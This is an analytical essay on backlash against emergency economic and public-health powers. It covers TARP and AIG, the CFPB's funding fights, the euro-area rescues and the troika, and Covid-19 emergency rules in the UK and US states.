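Much of the fury of early 2009 was about $165 million in retention bonuses that AIG paid in March, mostly to staff of the unit whose bets had brought the company down. The bonuses were less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly $182 billion that the government had by then committed to AIG. A new limit on bonuses did not apply to them, because Congress had exempted contracts signed before February 11. Within days the House voted 328 to 93 to tax such bonuses at 90 percent, but the bill died in the Senate. AIG also disclosed that it had used $12.9 billion of its rescue money to pay in full what it owed Goldman Sachs, the bank Paulson used to run.

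Homeowners got much less than banks. The Treasury first set aside $50 billion of TARP money to prevent foreclosures and ended up spending $31 billion. Officials said the main program would help three to four million households, but fewer than two million received a permanent change to their loans. Because the Treasury gave this money away instead of lending it, help for homeowners is the largest cost in TARP's final accounts, even though banks received about eight times as much. Officials who defend TARP by its final cost are therefore using a measure that makes helping homeowners look more expensive than helping banks.

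Yet many opponents thought homeowners had received too much. The Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009 and 2010, took its name from a televised outburst in February 2009, in which the CNBC reporter Rick Santelli attacked Obama's mortgage plan for making careful people pay for "the losers' mortgages". People on the left and right agreed that the government had rescued the undeserving, but disagreed about who they were, so no redistribution of the money could have satisfied both. The wording of a poll question could also change the result. In September 2008 Pew asked about the government "potentially investing billions" to keep markets secure, and 57 percent approved. The *Los Angeles Times* and Bloomberg asked that same week about using taxpayers' dollars to rescue private firms, and 31 percent approved.

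### Did the vote cost members their seats?

Members of Congress feared that it would. In *Swing District Congressmen Doomed Bailout* (2008), the election forecaster Nate Silver counted 38 House members in close races at the time of the first vote. Only 8 of them voted for the rescue, and 30 voted against. The other members split almost evenly, 197 to 198. Donors, however, may have pushed members to support the rescue. In *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis* (2010), the economists Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi found that representatives who had received more money from the financial industry were more likely to vote for it. This doesn't prove that the money bought votes, since banks also give to people who already agree with them, but it makes a charge of capture more believable.

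The most famous politician to lose his seat over a vote for TARP was Bob Bennett, a three-term Republican senator from Utah. Delegates at his party's convention in May 2010 chanted "TARP" and denied him the nomination. John Boehner and Paul Ryan also voted for TARP, but both later became Speaker of the House.

Cases like these can't settle the question, and simply comparing members who voted yes with those who voted no would mislead. The members in most danger had mostly voted no, so the rescue's supporters started out safer and would seem unharmed even if the vote had hurt them. By 2010 many Democrats had also cast other unpopular votes. In *One Vote Out of Step?* (2012), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues compared Democratic incumbents' results in the 2010 election, adjusting for the character of their districts. They estimated that voting for Obama's health care law cost the party about 25 seats,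 out of a net loss of 63. Any estimate of TARP's effect has to separate it from the effect of the health care vote. Members' fear of losing their seats over TARP, which was enough to defeat the first bill, is therefore better documented than actual losses.

### The Fed's emergency loans and the AIG suit

The loan to AIG did not need a vote in Congress. A 1932 addition to the Federal Reserve Act, Section 13(3), let the Fed lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if at least five of its governors agreed and the borrower could not get credit elsewhere. In March 2008, the Fed made its first such loan since the 1930s to help a rival buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns.

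In return for its rescue loan, AIG paid a very high interest rate and gave the government almost 80 percent of its shares. Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, run by its former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for about $40 billion, arguing that the law allowed the Fed to charge interest but not to take over the company. In June 2015 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims agreed that the Fed had acted unlawfully but awarded nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. An appeals court threw out the finding in 2017, holding that any claim over the shares belonged to AIG, not to its shareholders. AIG's board had decided in 2013 not to join the suit, so the courts never finally settled whether the Fed could lawfully demand the shares.

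Greenberg's legal complaint was that the government had been too hard on AIG. Most of the public thought it had been too soft, but a court could hear only his complaint.

Congress narrowed the Fed's emergency lending power in Dodd-Frank. The Fed may now lend in an emergency only through programs open to a broad group of borrowers, not to save a single company. It needs the Treasury secretary's approval, may not lend to insolvent firms, and must report to Congress within seven days. A separate procedure lets regulators take over and wind down a large failing firm. In *Firefighting* (2019), Geithner, Paulson and Ben Bernanke, who led the Fed in 2008, argued that these limits could leave officials without the powers they need in the next panic. Warren, by then a senator, had complained that the Fed's own rules for applying the limits were too loose. In 2020 the Fed used the narrowed power to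 support corporate bonds and city governments, markets it had not supported in 2008. The reform mostly restricted who could benefit and made an elected president's appointee share responsibility for the loans. That is a sensible answer to the AIG complaint, though it does little to limit the size of the loans.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

TARP was temporary, but Dodd-Frank created permanent institutions, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes and enforces rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. Warren had proposed a similar body in 2007, before the crisis peaked. The early date is weak evidence that officials wanted the power all along (see Section 1), because Warren was responding to the risky lending that helped cause the crisis.

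Her plan called for a commission, but Congress chose a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could remove only for neglect or misconduct. Congress also gave up its yearly vote on the bureau's budget. Instead, the Fed must transfer whatever amount the director considers "reasonably necessary" each quarter, up to a cap set as a share of the Fed's operating expenses. This was meant to keep the banks' allies in Congress from underfunding the bureau.

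Opponents objected to the structure at once. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators vowed to block any nominee for director until Congress replaced the post with a board and took control of the budget. The bureau had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. Its defenders answer that all financial regulators except the agencies for securities and commodity futures are also funded outside the yearly budget, as Orrick's *CRS report on CFPB budget and funding structure receives update* (2025) notes. This is a fair reply to the objection about funding, but not to the objection about combining independent funding with a single director, because most of those regulators have boards and many collect fees from the firms they oversee.

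The two complaints reached the Supreme Court separately. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), a law firm under investigation argued that the director's protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. The Court agreed by 5 to 4, because one person with so much executive power must answer to the president. It kept the bureau but allowed presidents to fire the director at will. In May 2024, the Court upheld the bureau's funding by 7 to 2 in a case brought by payday lenders. Justice Clarence Thomas, one of its most conservative members, wrote that the Constitution requires only a law that names the source and purpose of the money.

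The bureau's loss in court, which let the president fire its director at will, mattered more than its win on funding. President Trump fired the director, Rohit Chopra, on February 1, 2025, and later put his budget director, Russell Vought, in charge. The day after taking over, Vought asked the Fed for $0. Mick Mulvaney had done the same for one quarter in 2018, and both said the bureau could operate on its reserves. In July 2025 Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 percent of the Fed's expenses to 6.5 percent, which reduced that year's maximum from $823 million to $446 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

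In November, with the reserves spent, Vought tried a new argument. By statute, the bureau's money comes from the Fed's "combined earnings". The Justice Department advised him that this meant profits, and the Fed was running at a loss. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026), on a blog for the industry's lawyers, defends this reading and argues that the alternative raises a constitutional problem. Two federal courts rejected it. The second was the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Its *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the move "a transparent attempt" to shut the agency and quoted an interview in which Vought said he wanted to "close down the agency". The court permanently barred the bureau from relying on the Justice Department's opinion, as Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) explains.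 This campaign to close the agency, led by its own head, is backlash by the definition in section 1.

Courts have also delayed the layoffs. The administration first tried to cut up to 90 percent of the staff. In June 2026 an appeals court refused to let it immediately cut about two-thirds of the staff, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). In July a judge approved an agreement with the staff union that froze the layoffs until the Senate confirms a director, as Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*. The nominee is Brian Johnson, an executive at the bank Capital One and a former deputy director of the bureau. A Senate committee approved him in September, 13 to 11 along party lines, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026).

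The bureau still exists, but it does much less. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026, found that almost 40 percent of the staff had left between January 2025 and July 2026. The bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations of firms and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It had opened one new case since adopting its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. The bureau told GAO it wanted to reduce the burden on business and respect the limits of its authority, but it did not answer questions about trends in its supervision. It has also stopped publishing consumers' accounts of their complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

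### The Financial Stability Oversight Council and MetLife

AIG had grown dangerous partly because no single regulator was watching all of it. To address this, Dodd-Frank created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The council can designate a nonbank company as systemically important if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary. It puts the company under the Fed's supervision and lets the Fed make it hold more capital. The council designated AIG, the insurer Prudential and General Electric's lending arm in 2013, and MetLife, the largest American life insurer, in December 2014.

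MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer canceled the designation as arbitrary. The council had promised in its guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it had assumed MetLife's distress and asked what would follow. It had not estimated the losses that MetLife's failure would cause others, and it had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The council's approach had some logic, since AIG had also looked sound until shortly before it collapsed. But a court can easily justify intervening when an agency skips part of a test it has published.

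The Obama administration appealed, and the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018. General Electric's lending arm had already shed enough assets to leave the list. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, which left the list with no companies on it. The officials who held the power had stopped using it, although Congress had not repealed it and no court had struck it down.

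### Did insulation protect these bodies?

Insulation from yearly budget votes protected the consumer bureau for about 14 years. Republicans controlled the House from 2011 to 2019, and many of them wanted to shrink the bureau. If its funding had depended on those votes, they could have cut it in any spending deal. Instead, its funding cap rose from $598 million in 2013 to $785 million in 2024. Even in 2025 and 2026, the judges who kept the bureau operating relied on the statute that entitles it to money from the Federal Reserve.

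There is also good support for the opposite view, that insulation made the bureau more vulnerable. The single director and separate budget gave opponents grounds for two constitutional cases and a complaint that even supporters of consumer protection could make: nobody had elected the bureau's officials, and nobody could overrule them. Insulation also concentrated power in one director, who decided how much money was "reasonably necessary." Once *Seila Law* let the president choose and fire the director freely, the president could install one who would request nothing. A board with members from both parties would have been harder to redirect quickly. *The CFPB* (Brown and Silberman, 2026) argues that large policy swings between directors have damaged the bureau's credibility, and it calls for structural reform. Silberman makes this criticism as a former acting deputy director of the bureau,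 not as an opponent.

But the bureau's structure was probably not what its fiercest opponents minded most. *Seila Law* gave them much of the accountability they had asked for, yet five years later they were trying to close the bureau. The stability council's power over companies like MetLife fell out of use sooner, even though a cabinet member had chaired the council from the start. Insulation from Congress gave the bureau time, but it also gave opponents a reasonable argument against the bureau, and it offered little protection from a president who wanted the work to stop.

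## The euro rescues and the troika

During the panic of 2008, the United States had a treasury that could borrow and a Congress that could vote money. In the spring of 2010, the eurozone's 16 countries shared a currency but had no common treasury or legislature with those powers. Under the EU's treaties, neither the Union nor its members may take on another government's debts, and the European Central Bank (ECB) may not lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. The founders, Germany above all, had planned the eurozone this way because they reasoned that governments would borrow carefully if investors knew that nobody would bail those governments out.

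For years, investors lent to Greece at almost the German interest rate. Then, in October 2009, a new Greek government announced that the budget deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported. The final figure for that year was about 15 percent of annual output, five times the EU limit. By April 2010 Greece could no longer borrow at a rate it could afford, and French and German banks held many of its bonds.

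### A fund outside EU law

On May 2, 2010, the other euro governments promised Greece €80 billion in loans, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) added €30 billion. The following weekend, finance ministers created a temporary fund to lend to other euro countries that got into trouble. This fund, the European Financial Stability Facility, was a company under Luxembourg law, and the euro governments guaranteed up to €440 billion of its debts. The EU itself set up a smaller fund under a treaty article that allows aid to countries in difficulty because of natural disasters or "exceptional occurrences" beyond their control. A debt crisis fit that description only loosely. Ireland and Portugal borrowed from both funds within a year.

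The permanent successor, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), opened in September 2012 and can lend up to €500 billion. It is an international organization with its own treaty, not an EU institution. EU members outside the euro did not want to pay for it, and a separate treaty could take effect once countries providing 90 percent of the capital had ratified it, so one small country could not delay it. But the European Parliament has no vote on the ESM's loans. Member countries vote in proportion to their capital shares, and even the emergency procedure requires 85 percent of the votes, so Germany, France and Italy can each block a rescue. The German parliament must also approve each rescue.

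Thomas Pringle, an independent member of the Irish parliament, argued in court that the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) broke the EU's ban on bailouts. In November 2012 the EU Court of Justice disagreed. It held that the ban exists to keep governments under pressure to budget soundly, and that a loan does not remove that pressure if it has strict conditions and must be repaid. The harsh conditions that borrowers resented therefore helped make the rescues lawful. The court added that governments were not applying EU law when they set up the ESM, so the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights did not bind them. In 2016 it narrowed this gap by ruling that the European Commission must respect the charter even when it works for the ESM.

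### Greece under the troika

The Commission, the ECB and the IMF, together known as the troika, negotiated the conditions and checked whether borrowers met them. Troika staff visited every few months, and the lenders paid the next installment only if the reviews went well. The ECB's role was awkward because it also decided whether a country's banks could get emergency cash. In November 2010 its president wrote to Ireland's finance minister that the ECB would authorize more emergency lending only if Ireland asked for a rescue.

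The first Greek program required a deficit below 3 percent of output by 2014. Greece cut public wages and pensions and raised its main sales tax from 19 to 23 percent. The second program, in March 2012, cut the minimum wage by 22 percent, and private bondholders accepted a loss of more than half the face value of their bonds. By 2013 the economy was about a quarter smaller than in 2008, and more than one in four workers was unemployed.

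The IMF published a critical review of the first program that year. The IMF had expected unemployment of about 15 percent in 2012, but the actual rate was about 25 percent. It conceded in the review that writing down the debt at the start would have been better for Greece, and that the delay had given private creditors time to get their money out. This strongly supports the complaint that the loans to Greece rescued foreign banks first.

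The Greek parliament approved these programs, but the alternative was bankruptcy. In October 2011 Prime Minister George Papandreou announced a referendum on the second one. The German and French leaders held back the next loan installment and told him the vote would really be about whether Greece stayed in the euro. He dropped the referendum and resigned within days, and a former vice-president of the ECB took over, leading a coalition government.

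### The referendum of July 2015

In January 2015 Greeks elected the left-wing party Syriza, which had promised to end the troika's programs. After five months of failed talks, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' latest terms on eight days' notice and recommended a No vote. The ECB refused to raise its emergency lending to Greek banks, and the government closed the banks and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. On July 5, 61.3 percent voted No, on a turnout of 62.5 percent.

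Eight days later, after an all-night summit, Tsipras accepted terms that were in several respects tougher than those the voters had rejected. The ESM would lend Greece up to €86 billion over three years. In return, Greece would raise sales taxes, cut pension spending, move state assets into a privatization fund, and get the creditors' agreement on relevant draft laws before submitting them to parliament.

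The Greek referendum settled less than critics of the euro rescues suggest when they call its aftermath the plainest case of creditors overriding a vote. The ballot asked about the terms of a loan, polls showed that most Greeks wanted to keep the euro, and a Greek majority could not oblige Slovak or German taxpayers to lend on other terms. Tsipras also won re-election that September with 35.5 percent of the vote, slightly less than in January, although turnout fell by more than seven percentage points. The rescues' weakness was that each parliament answered to its own voters, and no elected body answered to both the lenders and the borrowers. The troika came closest to that role, but it was unelected. This is one reason the euro crisis figures in Christian Kreuder-Sonnen's theory of international emergency powers, which a later section covers.

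### Trust among creditors and debtors

The Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asks people whether they tend to trust the EU. These figures come from *Methodological note Euroscepticism*, by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

| Percent who tend to trust the EU | May 2007 | November 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 63 | 18 | −45 |
| Spain | 65 | 20 | −45 |
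| Italy | 58 | 31 | −27 |
| Germany | 56 | 30 | −26 |
| Ireland | 54 | 29 | −25 |
| France | 51 | 34 | −17 |
| Finland | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| Austria | 46 | 37 | −9 |

Trust in the EU fell as far in Germany, the largest creditor, as in Ireland, which was under a troika program. ECFR's *The remarkable rise of continental Euroscepticism* reports that people in both debtor and creditor countries felt like victims. Debtors found that they could change their government but not its policies, and creditors thought they were paying for debts they could not control. It also reports a steep fall in Britain, which had kept the pound, so the troika cannot explain all of the decline.

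The rescue programs probably explain some of the loss of trust. Drakos, Kallandranis and Karidis (2018) analyzed individual Eurobarometer answers in a model that included economic performance, and found that trust in institutions eroded substantially in countries with credit downgrades and rescue programs. The effect of a program is hard to separate from that of the slump, though, because only countries in deep trouble ask for a program.

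By the spring of 2026, trust in the EU had diverged widely among the debtor countries. It stood at 79 percent in Portugal, the highest in the Union, and 36 percent in Greece, the lowest, according to the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026). Portugal had spent three years under the troika, while Greece had spent eight and suffered a much deeper slump. *Public opinion and the EU in the age of Trump's decrees* (Debomy, 2026) reports that over 80 percent of people in Ireland and Portugal call EU membership a good thing, against 34 percent in Greece. Yet Greece is also among the countries where support for taking more decisions at EU level is strongest. Debomy interprets this as disappointed hope more than rejection. If so, most Greek distrust is not backlash in the sense used in section 1. The Alternative for Germany, a party founded in 2013 that wanted to dissolve the eurozone,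 was closer to that kind of backlash. It is now the second-largest party in the German parliament, although much of its later growth came from the issue of immigration.

Public trust in the ECB took longer to recover than trust in other EU bodies. *Citizens' attitudes towards the ECB, the euro and Economic and Monetary Union* (Bergbauer, Hernborg and colleagues, 2020) tracks net trust, the share of euro area residents who trust an institution minus the share who distrust it. Net trust in the ECB was lowest in spring 2014 and was still −2 in autumn 2019, when the figures for the Commission and the European Parliament had been positive again for two years. Trust in the bank relative to trust in national governments fell most in the countries the crisis hit hardest and in two creditor countries, Germany and the Netherlands. The survey asks about several EU institutions in a row, and people who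 know little about them may give each the same answer, so the figures partly measure feelings about the EU in general.

### A promise to buy bonds, and three court rulings

In July 2012 Spain had to pay more than 7 percent to borrow for ten years. Part of that rate reflected fear that the euro would break up, and the fear could be self-fulfilling, because a government paying 7 percent is more likely to default. On July 26 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, within its mandate. In September the bank explained that, under a program called Outright Monetary Transactions, it would buy a country's short-term bonds from investors, with no limit set in advance, as long as the country had an ESM program and kept to its conditions.

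Spain's borrowing costs fell to about 5 percent by the end of the year, and the ECB never bought any bonds under the program. Investors have little reason to sell in a panic when they know that a buyer with unlimited money is waiting, so the buyer may never have to act. Roth and Jonung (2019), in *Public support for the euro and trust in the ECB*, credit the announcement with swiftly resolving the debt crisis. The ESM's opening that autumn and other steps also helped, but borrowing costs began to fall within days of Draghi's speech.

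Peter Gauweiler, a conservative German politician, and other complainants challenged the ECB's promise to buy government bonds in the German Constitutional Court. They argued that choosing which governments to support, and on what conditions, is economic policy, which the treaties leave to elected governments. In early 2014 the court largely agreed and, for the first time in its history, referred a case to the EU Court of Justice. That court upheld the program in June 2015. It accepted the ECB's argument that fear of a euro breakup had kept its interest rate decisions from taking effect in countries like Spain, so the purchases counted as monetary policy. The German court accepted the ruling in 2016.

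Germany's constitutional court did not give way the next time. In 2015 the ECB had started buying government bonds across the eurozone to raise inflation, and it eventually held more than €2 trillion of them. The EU's Court of Justice approved this program too. In May 2020 the German court ruled, by seven votes to one, that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the benefits against the side effects on savers, house prices and pensions. The German court called the EU court's reasoning incomprehensible and declared that the EU court's judgment did not bind Germany. It ordered Germany's central bank to stop taking part within three months unless the ECB supplied a proper assessment. The ECB released documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases continued.

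The complaint against the ECB resembles the one that won MetLife its case in 2016, that an expert body had not considered the costs of its decision. Having to give reasons to a court is one of the few checks on a central bank that voters cannot remove, and it placed little burden on the ECB. The serious objection is that the demand came from a national court. If every national court may decide when EU judgments bind, those judgments do not bind reliably. The Polish government, which was then fighting the EU court over Poland's treatment of judges, praised the German ruling.

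### The credit line nobody used

Distrust of the rescues discouraged countries from taking ESM loans in the next crisis. In May 2020 the ESM offered each euro country a pandemic credit line worth 2 percent of its annual output, about €240 billion in all. The only condition was that countries spend the money on pandemic-related health costs. For Italy, the loans would at first have been clearly cheaper than selling its own bonds. The offer stayed open until the end of 2022, but no country drew on it.

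Economists call this stigma, meaning that a borrower avoids help it could use because asking for it looks bad. Investors might take a request to the ESM as a sign of distress, and voters associated the ESM with the troika. Italy's largest governing party, the Five Star Movement, refused the credit line, while its coalition partner, the Democratic Party, wanted it. Opponents also feared that the lenders would add conditions later, although the Commission had promised not to.

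There are other possible reasons why governments didn't borrow from the ESM. ECB bond purchases soon made ordinary borrowing cheap, and a large EU recovery fund was on its way. But in the same months, 19 EU countries signed up for a Commission loan program that supported the wages of people on reduced hours. Italy borrowed €27 billion and Spain €21 billion. Those loans were more attractive because they ran longer, but governments were evidently willing to borrow from Europe as long as the lender was not the ESM.

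Italy has also blocked the ESM's reform. In 2021 the euro countries signed an amended treaty that would let the ESM lend to the eurozone's fund for winding up failing banks and make precautionary credit easier to get. Every member must ratify it, but in December 2023 the Italian Chamber of Deputies rejected it by 184 votes to 72, with 44 abstentions (Bonini, 2023). Italians worried that the ESM would make them restructure their public debt in exchange for help, according to RANE's *Understanding Italy's Opposition to Reforming the EU's Bailout Fund* (2023). The worry is understandable for a country with so much debt. The Italian business site FIRSTonline pointed out that the reform's test of whether a country's debt is sustainable could frighten investors. Party politics also matters. MNI's *EU Loses Patience As Italy Blocks Bank Backstop* cites Italian sources who said Prime Minister Giorgia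 Meloni could force the treaty through, but that rebels in her own party and the allied League would cause her significant trouble.

*Italy Should Ratify the ESM While it Still Can* (Buti and Vignali, 2026) argued in March 2026 that calm markets gave Italy a chance to ratify the reform from a position of strength, but Italy did not ratify it. By May, Italy's partners had stopped asking, Bonini (2026) reported in *ESM*, and Eunews (2026) expected them to wait for Italy's 2027 general election. Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January, has ratified the reform, so Italy is again the only country that has not. The ESM's managing director repeated on November 9 that the treaty needs ratifying, but there was no sign that Italy would do it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mes*.

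Italy has not tried to leave the ESM or close it, so this falls short of backlash. The existing fund can still lend. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the Greek minister who now chairs its board of governors, said so in June, but he also called the missing backstop a lost opportunity for Europe, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. Banks in all 21 member countries have a weaker safety net because of one parliament's distrust.

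### Can a successful rescue make up for weak authorization?

Defenders of the rescues point out that no country left the euro and that five more have joined since 2010. Greece's deficit in 2009 was about 10 percent of output even before interest payments. Without loans, it would have had to close that gap almost at once, even if it had defaulted on its old debts, so the programs let it cut more slowly than the markets would have allowed. Every country that took rescue loans has returned to normal borrowing. In spring 2026, 82 percent of people in the euro area supported the currency, according to the European Commission, and the ECB (2025) finds that differences between countries have narrowed significantly.

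The rescues succeeded in preventing a breakup of the euro area, though that is a low standard. The IMF's own review suggests that writing down Greek debt earlier could have achieved the same result with less suffering.

Voters also seem to have credited the success more to the currency than to its rescuers. Support for the euro dipped only slightly during the crisis, while trust in the ECB collapsed. Roth and Jonung find that unemployment drove much of the change in both, and that falling unemployment later restored all the lost support for the euro but only part of the lost trust in the ECB. They suggest that the euro's popularity gave the ECB's bond buying political legitimacy and shielded it from criticism. It may have had that political effect, but people can want to keep a currency without agreeing to a particular way of saving it, so a Greek could consistently support the euro and vote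 No in 2015.

Ireland and Portugal are the best evidence that results can make up for weak authorization, because trust returned there once the recovery reached the people who had paid for it. In Greece the recovery came late and trust has not returned. Even where results persuade people, they take years to do so, and an emergency lender needs countries to be willing to turn to it when the next crisis starts. The ECB's 2012 promise also depended on that willingness, because it covered only countries that had first turned to the ESM. In July 2022, as Italy's borrowing costs rose again, the ECB announced a new bond-buying program that does not require an ESM loan.

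## Covid-19 emergency rules inside countries

Covid-19 rules directly limited whom people could meet, when they could leave home and whether they could visit a parent in a care home, whereas the euro rescues had reached most people indirectly, through taxes, wages and pensions. Governments made the Covid-19 rules under domestic law because the World Health Organization could only recommend measures. The UK put a two-year limit on its new emergency act but made most of its lockdown rules under an older act. In many American states, governors declared an emergency and then kept renewing it themselves.

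### The UK's two acts

The UK already had a law for national emergencies, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers issue sweeping regulations immediately, but these lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and ministers must renew them every 30 days. In March 2020 officials advised against using it. They doubted that an epidemic everyone could see coming met the act's test of urgency, and they warned the prime minister, Boris Johnson, that using it "would undoubtedly signal lack of grip". One briefing also listed "substantial and repeated Parliamentary scrutiny" among the practical and political considerations. *Core decision-making and political governance*, the second report of the official Covid-19 inquiry, quotes these papers (Hallett, 2025).

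Ministers chose to seek a new law, the Coronavirus Act 2020, partly so that Parliament could examine the powers in advance. Parliament passed it in three sitting days, finishing on March 25. Most of the act's provisions would expire after two years, and ministers had to report on it every two months. MPs also voted every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers, a check that opposition MPs had secured, according to the Legal Action Group. MPs could only accept or reject the powers as a package. According to CVRO (2021), a University of Birmingham project that monitored the reviews, the Conservative MP David Davis had warned that this would make the review "a rubber stamp". MPs renewed the act at all three reviews.

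But the Coronavirus Act contained no power to impose a lockdown in England. Ministers used the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 instead, which lets them put urgent regulations into force at once. Parliament then has 28 days, not counting recesses, to approve the regulations, and it cannot amend them. Johnson announced the first lockdown on March 23, the regulations took effect on March 26, and the House of Commons approved them on May 4. The Coronavirus Act's two-year limit and six-monthly votes therefore did not cover the rules that most affected people's lives. Ronan Cormacain, a specialist in legislation, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the arrangements for reviewing the Coronavirus Act were relatively good, but there was little provision for reviewing the lockdown regulations.

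By March 2022 the government had laid 582 Covid-related sets of regulations and orders before Parliament. It had used the urgent procedure for 118 of them, including 100 under the 1984 act, according to the Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard*. Hallett found that some were not urgent. On May 11, 2020, the government advised people to wear face coverings. It did not require them on public transport until June 15, yet it still imposed the requirement without a prior vote. That September, Conservative rebels won a promise that ministers would consult Parliament on major lockdown measures. The Commons approved the second national lockdown by 516 to 38 the day before it began, which showed that a vote in advance was possible.

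The haste also hurt people accused of breaking the rules. Ministers amended the travel regulations for England 57 times, and police chiefs once saw a new law only 16 minutes before it took effect. Prosecutors brought 311 cases under the Coronavirus Act, all of them wrongly charged, and courts had to overturn 53 convictions. About one in five prosecutions under the separate coronavirus regulations were also wrong (532 of 2,607). On-the-spot fines reached £10,000 for organizing a large gathering. Most people did not contest their fines, so nobody knows how many were mistakes.

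Most of the act's temporary powers had ended by March 2022, as Parliament had been told they would. One that remained let coroners hold inquests into Covid deaths without a jury. Ministers extended it for a few months, and Parliament then put it into ordinary law for at least two more years, according to the UK Government's *14th Coronavirus Act report* (2022). This is a very small example of a ratchet. The 1984 act has no expiry date, and a minister could still use it to order a lockdown before Parliament votes.

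### American governors and the courts

All 50 US governors used sweeping emergency powers during the pandemic, according to *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026). Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan limited what shops could sell, and Andrew Cuomo of New York required bars to serve food with alcohol. *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that an emergency is by definition short and needs an immediate response. The laws behind these orders suited short emergencies such as hurricanes, which end before anyone has to decide who may extend the emergency.

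Michigan had a 1976 emergency law that required the legislature's approval after 28 days and a 1945 emergency law that had no time limit. When the Republican legislature refused to extend the emergency beyond April 30, 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, continued it under the 1945 law. On October 2, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled unanimously that her authority under the 1976 law had ended in April. It also struck down the 1945 law, by 4 to 3, because the law gave the governor legislative power for an unlimited time and required only that her orders be reasonable and necessary. Within days, the state health department reimposed many of the restrictions under the public health code.

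The Wisconsin Supreme Court had already struck down its state's stay-at-home order on May 13, also by 4 to 3, in a case brought by Republican legislators. The state's top health official had issued the order without the usual rule-making procedure, which gives legislators a chance to object. According to *Emergency Powers and State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, both courts relied on the principle that a legislature may not hand its lawmaking power to the executive, which state courts generally enforce more strictly than federal courts do.

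### What the new state laws took away

By September 2021, at least 26 U.S. states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health powers, according to KFF Health News' *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic*. The Center for Public Health Law Research at Temple University counted 21 states between January 2021 and May 2022, but it included only limits on state executives' emergency authority.

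Many of these laws limit how long an emergency can last, or let legislators end or extend it. These limits change who decides whether an emergency continues, but keep every emergency measure available. They can slow a response because most state legislatures meet for only part of the year, but a state can solve that by letting legislators call themselves into session.

Bans on particular measures do more damage to the next response. At least 17 states banned Covid-19 vaccine mandates or vaccine passports or made the requirements easier to avoid, and at least nine banned or limited mask mandates, according to Medical Xpress (2021). Officials in these states may be unable to use a measure they need in a future outbreak, no matter how many legislators would support it. In Arkansas, Governor Asa Hutchinson signed a ban on most mask mandates in April 2021, when cases were low. By August hospitals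 were filling up, and he said he regretted signing it and asked legislators to let schools require masks. They refused, and a judge then suspended the ban.

Under the definition in section 1, a time limit on emergencies counts as ordinary opposition, but laws meant to leave health agencies unable to act count as backlash. Schwab calls the laws limiting governors a shortsighted overcorrection. That seems right for the bans, but less so for the time limits, which were overdue, judging by Michigan's history.

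Weiss (2021) argues in *Binding the Bound* that Americans resisted the rules partly because state laws gave governors nearly all the power to make them. Party conflict might instead explain the resistance in Michigan and Wisconsin, which both had Democratic governors and Republican legislatures, but it does not explain Ohio, where Republican legislators overrode a Republican governor's veto in March 2021 to give themselves the power to cancel health orders. The UK fits Weiss's argument less well, because ministers there held much the same power and Parliament never took it away. A British government normally has a majority in the Commons, so angry legislators have fewer chances to act.

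### When rule-makers broke the rules

On May 22, 2020, two British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's senior adviser, had traveled 420 km to his family's estate during the lockdown with his child and his wife, who was thought to have Covid-19. Scotland's chief medical officer and a prominent government modeler had already resigned over their own lockdown breaches. Cummings stayed in his job, and the government defended him.

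Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020), in *The Cummings effect*, a letter in the medical journal The Lancet, measured changes in public confidence using 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales between April 24 and June 11. People in England rated their confidence in the UK government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7. Those in Scotland and Wales rated their own governments, in which Cummings had no role. The survey also asked about the health service and access to food and medicine, because confidence in these should also have fallen if people had simply become gloomier.

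Only confidence in the UK government fell sharply, by 0.4 points between May 21 and May 25, according to City AM's *Dominic Cummings' lockdown trip harmed confidence in Covid-19 response*. It had not recovered by mid-June. The timing and the two comparisons strongly suggest that Cummings' trip caused the sudden drop. The lasting gap is harder to interpret, because England had begun to ease its lockdown earlier in May while Scotland and Wales held back, and confidence in England had already fallen once because of that. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020) thought the affair might have been a "last straw" for people who already had little trust.

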